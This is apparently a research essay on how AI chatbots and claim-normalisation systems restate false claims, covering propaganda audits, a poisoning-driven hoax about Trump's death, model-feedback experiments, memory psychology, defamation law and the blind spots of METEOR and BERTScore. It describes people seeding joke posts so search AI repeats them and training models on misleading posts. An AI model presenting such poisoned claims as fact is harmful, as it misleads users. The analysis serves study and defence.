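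Marchl and colleagues see Claude becoming more susceptible to propaganda, but three failures on 20 questions are weak evidence of a trend. If the questions were a random sample, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Claude had also failed three times, out of 45, in NewsGuard's May 2025 test of Russian falsehoods. The links it cited are stronger evidence of a change. In all three failures on the later, 20-question test, Claude cited Russian state-affiliated outlets or the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which it had rarely done before.

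In one of the political cases, a fake video with the logo of the French magazine *Le Point* claimed that 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers had deserted after medical treatment in France. A Pravda site repeated the story, and Claude then presented it as a real report in *Le Point*. An accurate version would name both sources, such as "A fake video claims that *Le Point* reported that 20,000 soldiers had deserted." Claude dropped the attribution to the video and kept only the one to the magazine. A sentence with only that attribution doesn't commit its author to the claim that the soldiers deserted, but it is still false because *Le Point* published no such report. A similar case involved a claim that Human Rights Watch had counted 450 Ukrainians a month dying in the Tisza river while fleeing the draft. Claude confirmed the figure and linked to an article that gave a total of 45 deaths.

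Anthropic replied to NewsGuard's questions by asking about the methodology. NewsGuard sent the details but had received no answer to its questions when it published three days later.

Chatbots did better in a later test, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (30 August 2026). Chomnalez and Blachez helped to write 30 questions about false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. Journalists put the questions to popular chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, and to the largest search engines, then compared the answers with NewsGuard's fact-checks. NPR concluded that the chatbots "did surprisingly well". The two tests were a few months apart and used the same kind of falsehood, chosen by two of the same researchers, but their results differed, so the results of a single audit shouldn't be taken as a fixed property of chatbots in general.

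On 28 August, Full Fact (2026) reported 39 major errors by ChatGPT, Grok and several versions of Gemini, which it had asked over five months about the claims it was checking. It doesn't give the total number of questions, so the error rate is unknown. Many of the errors repeated a falsehood already in circulation, for example that a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant was genuine. Others were new, as when Gemini 3.1 Pro dismissed real footage of a market fire as AI-generated. Only the repeated falsehoods are relevant to restatement.

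In one political case, the attribution itself was again false. Grok claimed that Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, had said that the UK had "lost its moral compass", but he hadn't. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash stated that the commentator Katie Hopkins was reported to have confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons. "Was reported" sounds cautious but doesn't identify a source the reader could question. Grok was still calling the power-plant picture real after Full Fact had published a correction. OpenAI and Google replied to Full Fact's findings, but X did not.

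The best-known figures on AI and news cover more than the loss of attribution and doubt. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) gives the main results of a study that the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) published in October 2025. Of the answers tested, 45% had at least one significant issue and 31% had sourcing problems. The EBU was still relying on these figures in July 2026.

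The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study* describes an earlier study in which 45 BBC journalists rated answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to 100 questions about the news in December 2024. Their seven criteria included source attribution and the separation of fact from opinion, and they found problems in 51% of the answers. An assistant that presented a minister's opinion as fact could have lost marks on either criterion. But an assistant that got an ordinary date wrong would also have lost marks, and most news questions contain no falsehood to endorse, so neither percentage measures how often assistants repeat misinformation.

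### The rabies hoax

The search engine DuckDuckGo says its Search Assist feature generates brief answers from web pages and links to one or two of them. In June 2026, someone asked DuckDuckGo when Donald Trump had died of rabies, and Search Assist replied that he "reportedly died of rabies" on 7 June. The answer also mentioned the death of Vice President JD Vance and unconventional treatments recommended by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. Trump and Vance were both alive, and the medical details were also false.

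Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* traces the story to a joke on Reddit, where members of a group called r/poisonai post absurdities in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. A website posing as a local broadcaster then published the story as news. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that Search Assist cited this site alongside an unrelated ABC News report about an Ohio man who really had died of rabies. Readers on Reddit could tell from the setting that the posts were jokes, but the fake news site removed that setting before Search Assist found the story, so the doubt disappeared without anyone dropping a reporting verb.

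The opening sentence alone doesn't endorse the hoax, because it says "reportedly", and one can write "Trump reportedly died of rabies, but he is alive" without contradiction. But the word doesn't identify who reported the death, and any doubt it expressed is lost in the expanded answer, where the headings "Date of Death" and "Circumstances Surrounding His Death" presuppose that he had died.

The question also assumed that the death had happened, much as the leading prompts in NewsGuard's audits assume that false claims are true, and nobody has shown that a neutral search would have produced the same answer. DuckDuckGo said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked". It corrected the result and said that it planned updates. The explanation is partly fair, since people had set out to fool such systems, but false posts are often written to deceive.

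### When the user supplies the post

People on X often ask about a post they are reading. According to DW, thousands of users have asked the platform's chatbot, "Hey, @Grok, is this true?" They want a verdict on the post rather than a summary of it. Grok's mistakes in Full Fact's tests are a reason to distrust its verdicts, but they are little evidence of whether it would say who made a claim if someone asked only what a post said.

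Some of Full Fact's prompts came closer to supplying the source because, as OpenAI pointed out in its reply, they contained links to social-media posts. But a link gives a chatbot less than the post itself would, because a chatbot that can't open the link has to rely on the wording of the question and whatever else it finds.

Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) describes a test that used Google Lens to search for screenshots from misleading videos about subjects such as the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, so the product definitely had access to the material. For at least ten of the videos, the AI overview failed to recognise that something was wrong and gave users false or misleading information. A still usually lacks the video's caption and the name of the account that posted it, so the overview had to identify a scene with no written claim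 to restate and often no speaker to name.

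## Whether naming the speaker is enough

A model that writes "A clinic says that root canal treatment causes cancer" doesn't endorse the false claim, but still repeats it in full. A person or another model that reads the sentence can drop "A clinic says that" and repeat the rest. Whether an attributed restatement is harmless therefore depends on what its readers do with it.

### Feeding articles back to the models that wrote them

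Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, studied what happens when those readers are models. The experiment simulated a small online community in which models wrote articles from conflicting accounts, and some of those articles became material for new ones.

Liu made false versions of twelve facts by changing one detail in each. Ten of the facts came from the fact-checking datasets FEVER and AVeriTeC, and two came from NASA's records. One false version moved a 2015 NASA briefing about Mars from Washington to Houston. Another put Prescott, Arizona, in the wrong county.

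For every fact, Liu ran a separate community with each of four models: Kimi-K2.6 and the Flash versions of Qwen3.8, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1. In each of five rounds, the model wrote two short articles for a general audience. For each article it received twelve pieces of text, of which six gave the false account, two gave the correct one and two supplied context. From the third round on, the remaining two were the model's own articles from the previous round in one branch of the experiment, and outside material in the other. Three quarters of the outside material gave the false account.

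Two of the models, GLM and Qwen, also served as judges and labelled the final articles. An article scores 1 for presence (P) if the complete false claim appears in it, including the false detail. It scores 1 for rejection (R) if its own account says that the claim is false, and 1 for endorsement (E) if its own account adopts the claim. Giving the correct venue does not count as rejecting the wrong one. An article reporting that most posts place the briefing in Houston and others in Washington therefore scores 1 for presence and 0 for both rejection and endorsement. Liu's main measure is

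U = P × (1 − R)

which equals 1 when the whole claim appears and the article does not reject it.

| Final-round articles, out of 96 | GLM's count: outside material → own articles | Qwen's count: outside material → own articles |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | 85 → 92 | 79 → 84 |
| Endorsement | 22 → 14 | 19 → 9 |
| Rejection | 15 → 18 | 15 → 18 |
| Presence without rejection (U) | 70 → 74 | 64 → 66 |
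| Correct account adopted | 25 → 22 | 23 → 22 |

When the models were given their own articles, more of the new articles contained the false claim and fewer endorsed it. We would expect this if the models were turning assertions into reports of what others say. Subtracting the endorsements from U leaves the articles that repeated the claim without taking a side, assuming no article both endorsed and rejected it. These rose from 48 to 60 by GLM's count and from 45 to 57 by Qwen's.

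The evidence that presence rose is stronger than the evidence that endorsement fell. By GLM's count, presence rose by 7.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.1 to 13.5. Endorsement fell by 8.3 points, but the interval runs from a fall of 22.9 to a rise of 6.3, so it may not have fallen at all. Both changes came mostly from one model, Kimi, which accounted for six of the seven extra articles with the false claim and six of the eight lost endorsements. By Qwen's count, presence in the other three models together fell slightly, from 65 articles to 63. The confidence intervals don't reflect this variation between models, because Liu resampled the facts and not the models.

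The high starting rate matters more than the change. Even without feedback, 85 of the 96 articles contained the complete false claim, although only 22 endorsed it. This is partly because false accounts outnumbered correct ones by three to one and nobody told the models to check anything. A writer given such material will naturally describe the disagreement. The models did better on facts they probably knew. Of 32 final articles about Prescott or about which number president Bill Clinton was, only one contained the false version without rejecting it. Most of the other facts were obscure, such as an actor's year of birth, and none was the kind of health claim that models have learned to reject.

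### Taking the false detail out

In a second experiment, Liu tested whether the claims survived because past articles contained them. Liu replaced the false detail in those articles with a vague phrase of the same length and left everything else, including the correct venue, unchanged. For example, "place the event in Houston" became "place it in one location". GLM and DeepSeek then wrote new articles from either the original or the edited versions.

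The edits made almost no difference. By GLM's count, 35 of 48 new articles contained the unrejected claim when the models saw the originals, and 36 did when they saw the edited versions. In a repeat run, both figures were 36. Qwen's counts were 38 and 34 in the first run, and 34 and 35 in the repeat. After seeing the edited article on the NASA briefing, a model again wrote that most community posts placed the event in Houston.

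This experiment was a weak test of whether attributed claims do damage. Across all fifteen facts, including three extra ones, only 28 of the 60 past articles had an edit that passed the checks. The rest were the same in both conditions. The six outside items with the false account also stayed in place, so a model could still find the detail there after it was removed from a past article. For one of the extra facts, a quotation, removing the detail did stop GLM from repeating the claim in both runs. A publisher who leaves out a false detail probably achieves little while other sources keep repeating it, but may achieve more where the detail is rare.

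Attribution can also disappear when models keep rewriting a text. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), models rewrote news articles 100 times in succession. They kept the main facts but lost the supporting details and the attribution. People who read the final versions answered 42% of factual questions correctly, compared with 81% for readers of the originals. Attribution lasted in Liu's experiment, perhaps because there were few rounds and because conflicting accounts, unlike a one-sided article, give a writer a reason to say who holds which view.

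### Repetition and forgotten speakers

Repetition alone can make a claim more believable to people, which is known as the illusory truth effect. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) describes the first demonstration, from 1977, in which students rated the truth of 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. They gave repeated statements higher ratings, whether the statements were true or false. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process and people take this ease as a sign of truth. In *The Truth About the Truth* (2010), a review of 51 studies, Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues found that people rated repeated statements about half a standard deviation higher than new ones.

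A restatement that names the speaker still repeats the claim. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand tested a similar case in *Prior exposure increases perceived accuracy of fake news* (2018). Seeing a false headline once made people rate it as more accurate later, even when it had carried a notice that fact-checkers disputed it. Repetition did not have this effect on absurd statements, such as that the earth is a perfect square, but most health rumours are far less absurd.

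Attribution may not help for long, partly because people often forget where they heard something. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) summarises source monitoring theory, which holds that someone can remember a message but misremember where it came from or whether it was true. A month later, a reader may remember a warning linking root canals to cancer but forget that it came from a clinic selling an alternative.

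Attribution can make a claim more persuasive. In *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction*, Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies, with 6,527 participants in total, and found that corrections worked less well when the misinformation came from a credible source. Opening with "A clinic says" may therefore be worse than opening with "An anonymous post says", even when both are accurate.

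Readers may also think they are discounting a text when they aren't. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries of user reviews, participants generally ranked the summaries as less influential than the reviews. But the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them that way.

### A misleading summary of a car accident

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) studied AI summaries and memory in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*. They showed people a short animated video of a car hitting a pedestrian at a junction with either a stop sign or a yield sign. One or two days later, everyone read a summary that named either the right sign or the wrong one, then answered questions about the video.

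*AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (SmarterArticles, 2026) gives the fullest account of the design and reports that 328 participants passed the attention checks. Of those who read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. With only two options, the misled group did slightly worse than chance. The researchers themselves put the wrong sign into the AI-written summaries, so the experiment measured the effect of such an error, not how often models make it.

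The researchers also told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a person had. Neither this nor participants' trust in AI affected how many were misled, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026).

The 39-point gap does not apply directly to social-media claims. Participants were recalling a detail of a video, about which nobody has a prior opinion, rather than judging whether a claim about the world was true. The summaries also stated the wrong sign as fact, and nobody tested the attributed version, "A witness says that there was a yield sign".

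Other experiments found smaller or less consistent effects. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* describes one with 180 people, in which a misleading chatbot produced the most false memories and misleading summaries alone had no reliable effect. The experiment in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) was somewhat closer to reading a social-media post, because its 432 participants read about an incident instead of watching it. A day later, they read an AI-generated police report of it. The same team's *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026) found that errors in such a report distorted people's memory of the incident, and that two safeguards, including active review of the report, gave partial protection.

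### Warnings and corrections

Readers learn from a warning that something may be wrong, but from an attribution only who is speaking. This may be why warnings have worked better than the label "written by AI" did in the accident study. In *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, Smołka and Rubínová (2026) showed 309 people four videos of similar surveillance missions and later exposed them to false details. People who then received a warning accepted fewer of the false details in a recognition test. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a warning that stressed how often an AI was wrong made people less likely to pick up its bias, though the task was classifying images of tissue samples.

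Corrections go further than naming the speaker, because they tell readers which claim is wrong. They usually work, but not completely. Psychologists call the false claim's remaining influence the continued influence effect. Walter and Tukachinsky found that this effect was small, with an average correlation of −0.05, and that corrections worked less well after a delay or after the falsehood had been repeated many times.

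Studies have reached different conclusions about whether corrections work better before or after a claim. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (2021), Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues showed 2,683 people headlines with a "true" or "false" tag before, beside or after each one, then had them rate the same headlines a week later. Tags after the headline reduced wrong answers by 25.3%, compared with 8.6% for tags beside it and 5.7% for tags before it. But a synthesis of 24 publications on AI-generated misinformation, with 33,801 participants, found that corrections before exposure worked most consistently. The Social Science Research Council's summary of that synthesis describes their effect as small to moderate and the effect of content labels as highly variable.

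Brashier and colleagues measured what people retained after a week, while the synthesis examined how accurate people thought the misinformation was, so the findings may not conflict. An early correction helps readers who will act on a summary today, because they can't stop reading before they reach it. Putting the claim first seems better for readers who may remember it for months, as in "A clinic says that root canal treatment causes cancer. It does not."

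A model's correction has to be definite to do much good. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. Some saw only the headlines, while others also saw fact-checks by people or by ChatGPT 3.5. The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones.

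Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points (d = 0.50, a medium effect), mostly because people believed more of the true headlines. ChatGPT's fact-checks did not raise it, even though the model correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines. It was unsure about the other two, and its answers increased belief in those headlines by 9 points. When unsure, it often began with "It is possible that", which some readers may have taken as mild support.

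This isn't strong evidence, since it comes from only two such headlines and a model from 2023. But it raises a problem for the compromise of naming the speaker and admitting that the model could not check the claim. That wording is honest and doesn't endorse the claim, but it could make readers more inclined to believe the claim than if they had seen it without comment.

### Repeating an accusation in law

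In English defamation law, naming the speaker generally doesn't excuse someone who repeats a damaging falsehood. Under the repetition rule, a newspaper that prints "A former patient says that Dr Shaw faked her qualifications" and defends the sentence as true has to prove that Dr Shaw faked them, not just that the patient said so. Lord Devlin wrote in *Lewis v Daily Telegraph* (1964) that adding a prefix such as "I have been told that" doesn't avoid liability. American courts start from a similar principle, that someone who repeats a libel is as liable as the person who first published it.

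The linguistic test for endorsement gives the opposite result, because the newspaper could add "but she did not" without contradicting itself. The law addresses harm, and Dr Shaw may lose her patients whether the newspaper endorses the accusation or only reports it.

There are exceptions when the public has an interest in knowing that someone made the accusation. In *Edwards v National Audubon Society* (1977), a US federal appeals court protected *The New York Times*, which had reported the society's accusation that some scientists who defended the pesticide DDT were being paid to lie. A prominent and responsible organisation had made the accusation against public figures, and the newspaper had reported it accurately without taking sides. American courts disagree about whether to recognise this privilege, called neutral reportage, and the Supreme Court has never adopted it. In England and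 Wales, the Defamation Act 2013 has a narrower version. A publisher relying on the public-interest defence does not lose it for failing to verify the allegations if the publisher gave an accurate and impartial account of a dispute involving the person suing.

"The health minister says that root canal treatment causes cancer" is worth reporting even though the claim is false, because voters should know that the minister said it. There is much less reason to report the same sentence about an anonymous account. Readers learn almost nothing from the attribution, so they mostly take away the claim.

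The analogy is only partial, because defamation law protects the reputations of people and organisations, not dental procedures such as root canals. The law also rests on assumptions about readers that the psychological evidence doesn't support. In *Charleston v News Group Newspapers* (1995), the House of Lords judged a damaging headline and pictures together with the article that corrected the impression they gave, although it accepted that some people would not have read the article.

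### Choosing between four formats

A developer can have a model restate the claim without attribution, attribute it, attribute and correct it, or leave it out. None of the experiments described here compared all four options on the same readers, so the ratings in this table are judgements based on separate pieces of evidence.

| Format | Internal search | Public summary | Debunking article |
|---|---|---|---|
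| **Bare:** "Root canal treatment causes cancer." | Best, if another field holds the speaker | Avoid; it endorses the claim | Only next to a verdict |
| **Attributed:** "A clinic says that root canal treatment causes cancer." | Usable, but harder to match | Acceptable if it matters who said it | Incomplete |
| **Attributed with a correction:** "A clinic says that root canal treatment causes cancer. It does not." | Unsuitable; it gives away the verdict | Best, if the correction is reliable | Best |
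| **Claim omitted:** "A clinic criticises a common dental treatment." | Useless; there is nothing to match | Good if the claim is a side issue | Unsuitable; readers can't tell which claim is false |

For internal search, the dangers of repetition hardly matter, because a program compares the sentences and the few people who see them know what they are. Researchers who study belief have another legitimate reason to restate a claim without naming the speaker. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations that reduce conspiracy beliefs, a model had to condense each participant's belief into one sentence without calling it a belief. Its instructions included "Frame it as an assertion." Participants then rated how strongly they believed the sentence. If it had begun with "Some people think that", even a sceptic could have agreed with it. Each participant had just written the claim themselves,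 so the summary exposed nobody to anything new.

The choice is hardest for a public summary. A correction helps if it is right, but a wrong one can mislead readers. In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, belief in true headlines fell by nearly 13 points when ChatGPT's fact-checks called them false. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but they still have little evidence to check a claim against when it is only a few hours old. The developer then has to choose between attributing the claim without correcting it and leaving it out.

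Leaving out a false claim works when the claim is incidental. Liu suggests that a general summary can mention a disagreement without repeating the disputed detail, and a summary of a long thread about dental costs loses little by omitting one commenter's theory about cancer. But if the theory is the whole post, a summary without it doesn't tell the reader what the post says. It could also mislead, since "A clinic criticises a common dental treatment" makes an absurd warning sound like an ordinary professional opinion. When the claim is the main point and nobody can yet check it, attributing it to the speaker is the least bad option, preferably with a description of the speaker that doesn't flatter them.

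A debunking article has to repeat the false claim, or readers who meet the claim later won't recognise it. Fact-checkers used to worry that this would spread the claim to people who had never heard it. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) tested this in three experiments with 1,718 people. A week after reading a correction of an unfamiliar false claim, participants on the whole held no stronger misconceptions than people who had seen neither the claim nor the correction.

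Corrections may also help with language models. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) trained models on posts spreading a misleading story about arson arrests during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Afterward, 15 of the models' 36 answers about the fires asserted the arrests. After training on corrective material, the count was 3 of 36, close to the 1 of 36 after neutral training. The rate for the misleading posts is uncertain because it varied between training runs, from 2 to 8 answers out of 12.

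## Why the usual scores miss endorsement

Adding "A clinic says that" to a normalised claim usually lowers its score. Researchers score these claims by comparing them with a fact-checker's reference claim, which often names no speaker, so the added words don't match anything in the reference.

The usual scores are ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore. Sundriyal and colleagues reported all three in 2023, along with BLEU, an older translation score. They used only METEOR for the 2025 competition.

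### How ROUGE and METEOR count words

Lin introduced the first of them in *ROUGE* (2004) as a way to compare a machine's summary with one that a person wrote. It counts the n-grams, or sequences of n words, that the two have in common. The basic version measures recall:

ROUGE-n recall = (reference n-grams that also occur in the output) ÷ (all n-grams in the reference)

ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. An output could get perfect recall by being very long, so researchers also calculate precision, the share of the output's words or word pairs that occur in the reference. They combine precision (P) and recall (R) as F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R).

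Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, proposed a more forgiving score for machine translation. Their program pairs words in the output with words in the reference. It looks first for identical words, then for words with the same stem, such as "cause" and "causes", and finally for synonyms. If m words match, in an output of t words and a reference of r words, then:

P = m ÷ t and R = m ÷ r

F = 10PR ÷ (R + 9P)

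This average gives recall nine times the weight of precision. The program then takes word order into account by grouping the matched words into as few chunks as possible, where a chunk is an unbroken run in the same order in both texts. With c chunks:

penalty = 0.5 × (c ÷ m)³

METEOR = F × (1 − penalty)

Krishna's *Source code for nltk.translate.meteor_score* gives these settings as the defaults for the software that Sundriyal and colleagues ran in 2023. When a post has two reference claims, the program keeps the higher score.

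### A denial outscores an accurate report

Take CLAN's reference claim "Root canal treatment causes cancer", which has five words. Each output in the table contains all five.

| Output | Words | Chunks | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 F1 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Root canal treatment causes cancer" | 5 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| "Root canal treatment never causes cancer" | 6 | 2 | 1.000 | 0.909 | 0.949 |
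| "A clinic says that root canal treatment causes cancer" | 9 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.714 | 0.922 |
| "A clinic reveals that root canal treatment causes cancer" | 9 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.714 | 0.922 |
| "Post denounces Hope4Cancer for saying root canal treatment causes cancer" | 10 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.905 |

The last output is the most accurate account of the post, whose author was attacking the clinic, but it has the lowest score. Five of its ten words match, so P is 0.5, R is 1 and F is 5 ÷ 5.5, or 0.909. The penalty for a single chunk is 0.004, which lowers the score to 0.905. In the denial, five of six words match, so F is 0.980. The word "never" splits the match into two chunks and raises the penalty to 0.032, but the score is still 0.949. The last output scores lower because it adds five words to report who said what, while the denial reverses the meaning with only one.

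"Says" and "reveals" get the same score, although only "reveals" commits the writer to the claim. Replacing "rightly" with "wrongly" in "A clinic rightly says that root canal treatment causes cancer" would also leave the score unchanged, at 0.905. Neither score gives credit for a word that isn't in the reference, whatever the word means.

Other settings don't help much. Lavie and Agarwal (2007) adjusted Meteor's constants to agree better with human ratings of translations. With their values for adequacy and fluency combined, the denial scores 0.84 and the report about the clinic 0.78, so the gap widens. ROUGE-2 recall is higher for the report, because "never" breaks up the pair "treatment causes" in the denial. But the report and the "reveals" sentence both get full marks, and on ROUGE-2 F1 the denial again scores higher than the report, 0.667 to 0.615.

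The organisers of the 2025 competition also removed punctuation before scoring, according to *AKCIT-FN at CheckThat! 2025*. Removing it makes sense for a measure of wording, but it deletes quotation marks and question marks, two of the signs that a writer isn't asserting something. "Root canal treatment causes cancer?" would score 0.996, the same as the statement.

Sawiński, Węcel and Księżniak (2025), in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2025*, give a similar example. Their reference claim is that dandelion root can kill 98% of cancer cells within 48 hours. An output saying that dandelion can "grow" 98% of cancer cells within 4 hours scores 84 out of 100, while the correct paraphrase "Dandelion kills 98% of cancer cells within 2 days" scores 63 and a looser one scores 25. *Reasoning-Guided Claim Normalization for Noisy Multilingual Social Media Posts* (2025) nevertheless uses METEOR as its main measure,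 citing its emphasis on similar meaning. METEOR does match some similar words, but it cannot detect how a sentence uses them.

### BERTScore and the death of George Floyd

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) introduced a score meant to recognise paraphrases. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", METEOR scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. It then matches each one to the most similar word in the other sentence, measured by cosine similarity. Recall is the average similarity of these best matches over the reference, precision is the average over the output, and F1 combines the two as in ROUGE.

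The numbers BERTScore uses to represent each word depend on context, so adding "never" can change those for "causes" and "cancer". The score may therefore reflect a denial. But it averages over all the words, and most words in a denial have a clear match in the reference.

In one of the examples published in 2023, the reference claim for the post about masks and George Floyd was "George Floyd and COVID-19 'never existed'." The BART model that Sundriyal and colleagues had fine-tuned produced "George Floyd died of COVID-19". That claim is false and the post's author never made it, yet it scored 90.33 out of 100, nearly as high as CACN's correct restatement, which scored 90.98.

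The gap of 0.65 is more significant than it looks, because BERTScore uses only a small part of its range. According to the developers' notes on PyPI's *BERTScore*, good and bad examples get very similar scores with one common family of language models, although the better one still tends to rank higher. Zhang and colleagues suggest stretching the scale by subtracting the average score of random sentence pairs, which makes the numbers easier to read but doesn't change the ranking. In the main 2023 comparison, all ten systems averaged between 84.65 and 89.00, so BART's invented cause of death scored higher than the best system's average.

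Sundriyal and colleagues noticed the problem and warned that such errors made BART untrustworthy for later steps such as verification. They also discuss the opposite case, in which a good output scored low. A post credited a former student in India with a home remedy of pepper, honey and ginger that could eliminate the effects of COVID-19. CACN's version scored 78.47 and the other two about 85, although the researchers judged CACN's correct and the most useful for fact-checking. All three outputs present the remedy as effective, including the one that names the student, because it states that he "found" a remedy that can reduce the effects of the disease. The difference in scores is therefore unrelated to endorsement.

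### What the human raters judged

Human ratings could have filled this gap. In 2023, five people rated the outputs of three systems for 50 posts, on a scale from 1 to 5. They judged five qualities:

- **Fluency:** whether the language is good.
- **Coherence:** whether the claim is well organised.
- **Relevance:** whether it selects the right content from the post.
- **Factual consistency:** whether its facts agree with the post.
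- **Self-contextualisation:** whether it contains the context that a fact-checker needs.

None of these scores measures whether the output presents the claim as true. Factual consistency comes closest, since a careful rater could mark down an output that only restates the claim when the post attacks it. But if the post's author believes that root canals cause cancer, the output "Root canal treatment causes cancer" is consistent with the post and deserves a 5. Self-contextualisation could cover who is making the claim, but its definition doesn't mention a speaker.

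CACN had the highest average on all five measures, with 4.34 for consistency and 4.39 for self-contextualisation. These scores suggest that its claims were clear and faithful, but they would be the same whether or not its outputs endorsed the false claims.

### The 2025 results

In the competition, dfkinit2b (the team of Anikina and colleagues) had the best English score, a METEOR average of 0.4569. Pramov and colleagues followed with 0.4521. The organisers' baseline, a fine-tuned mT5-large model, scored 0.2865 and beat three of the seventeen entries. Sundriyal and colleagues report top scores in other languages ranging from 0.1339 in Korean, which had no training data, to 0.6316 in Tamil.

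Wilder and colleagues also tried copying the first 100 characters of each post. This scored 0.23 on the English test set, higher than the last two entries. The copied text repeats whatever the post's author asserted, hashtags included, so a system can get a respectable score without restating anything.

Fact-checkers word the same claim differently, so a winning average below 0.5 doesn't mean that most of the claims were wrong. For example, of the two reference claims that Pramov and colleagues found for the post about Mike Pence's Twitter account, the first scores about 0.47 against the second. This is only one pair, but it suggests that the best systems may already match a given fact-checker's wording about as closely as another fact-checker would.

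Wilder and colleagues preferred some outputs with low scores. A fine-tuned Flan-T5 model got their highest score on the validation data, 0.5569, but they found that it often didn't produce proper claims. One of its outputs was "A Holocaust story told in the New York Times". They found the claims from a method that scored 0.2392 among the most useful, though this was an impression from the first few examples.

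### Better claims with the same score

Sawiński and colleagues, the OpenFact team, had their models review their own claims for up to ten rounds. The researchers read the results and found that the reviews had removed many factual errors, though they don't give a count. The average METEOR scores, out of 100, hardly changed. Llama 3.1 stayed at 24, DeepSeek-R1 went from 17 to 16, and GPT-4.1-mini went from 42 to 41. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini on reference claims raised its average by 16 points. A developer who went by the score would therefore have kept the fine-tuning and dropped the reviews, even though they removed errors.

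In one example, a post claimed that members of the AIUDF, an Indian political party, had raised the slogan "Pakistan Zindabad" at Silchar airport. The reference claim was "Pro-Pakistan slogans shouted outside an airport in India". Llama's first version named the party and the airport and scored 17. After reviewing it, the model hedged, writing that AIUDF members "allegedly raised pro-Pakistani slogans", and the score fell to 11.

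Nearly all of the drop in the METEOR score comes from changing "in Silchar Airport" to "at Silchar Airport", because the reference contains the word "in". The model also added "allegedly", which signals that the claim might be untrue, but this lowered the score by only about a tenth of a point.

Sawiński and colleagues considered "allegedly" inconsistent with the aims of claim normalisation. A developer writing for the public might want the word, but could not tell from a METEOR score whether the model had used it.

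### Checking a restatement against the post

Other measures compare the restatement with its source instead of the reference claim. Many of them rely on entailment, which holds between two texts when the second must be true if the first is. Sundriyal and colleagues mention FactCC, an entailment model trained partly on summaries with inserted errors. Given the source and a sentence from the summary, such a model predicts whether the sentence follows from the source.

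Checking entailment improves on counting words. "George Floyd died of COVID-19" doesn't follow from a post claiming that he never existed, so a good entailment model should reject it. The model should also reject "Root canal treatment never causes cancer" if the post claims that it does.

Suppose a clinic posts, "Root canal treatment causes cancer. Book a consultation today." The bare restatement "Root canal treatment causes cancer" passes an entailment check because it repeats the post's first sentence, even though the claim is false and the restatement asserts it. The check tests whether the restatement would be true if the post were true, so it measures only faithfulness to the post.

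The accurate version may even score worse. "A clinic says that root canal treatment causes cancer" doesn't strictly follow from the clinic's two sentences, because they never mention a clinic. The speaker's name is usually in the account name above the post, so a checker that receives only the text can't know who wrote it. A lenient checker would accept both versions, but a strict one might accept only the bare claim.

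The result changes when the post itself names a speaker. "Hope4Cancer says root canals cause cancer" doesn't entail that root canals cause cancer, so a good checker should reject the claim when it's restated without the attribution. An entailment check can catch some dropped attributions this way, as it did in the tests by Metropolitansky and Larson. It can't catch the most common case on social media, where the post's author is the one making the false claim.

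A researcher could put "A clinic posted the following" in front of the source. In principle, a restatement would then follow from the source only if it attributed the claim to the clinic. It is uncertain whether existing checkers would score attributed and unattributed restatements differently, and none of the studies described here tried this.

Another method, described by Sundriyal and colleagues, uses questions and compares the answers drawn from the summary with those drawn from the source. For the clinic's post, a natural question would be "What does root canal treatment cause?" The answer is "cancer" in the post, in the bare restatement, and in "A clinic falsely claims that root canal treatment causes cancer". Only a question about who makes the claim, or whether it is true, would distinguish the two summaries.

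### In defence of the scores

Lin, Banerjee and Lavie wanted a cheap way to tell whether a machine's text resembles a good human one, not whether it endorses a claim. Their scores measure that resemblance reasonably well. When Banerjee and Lavie compared METEOR with people's ratings of Chinese-to-English translations, the correlation across whole systems was 0.964, compared with 0.817 for BLEU. For individual sentences, METEOR's average correlation was only 0.331. It is therefore much better for comparing systems than for judging one sentence, and a developer shouldn't use it to decide whether a particular restatement is fit to publish.

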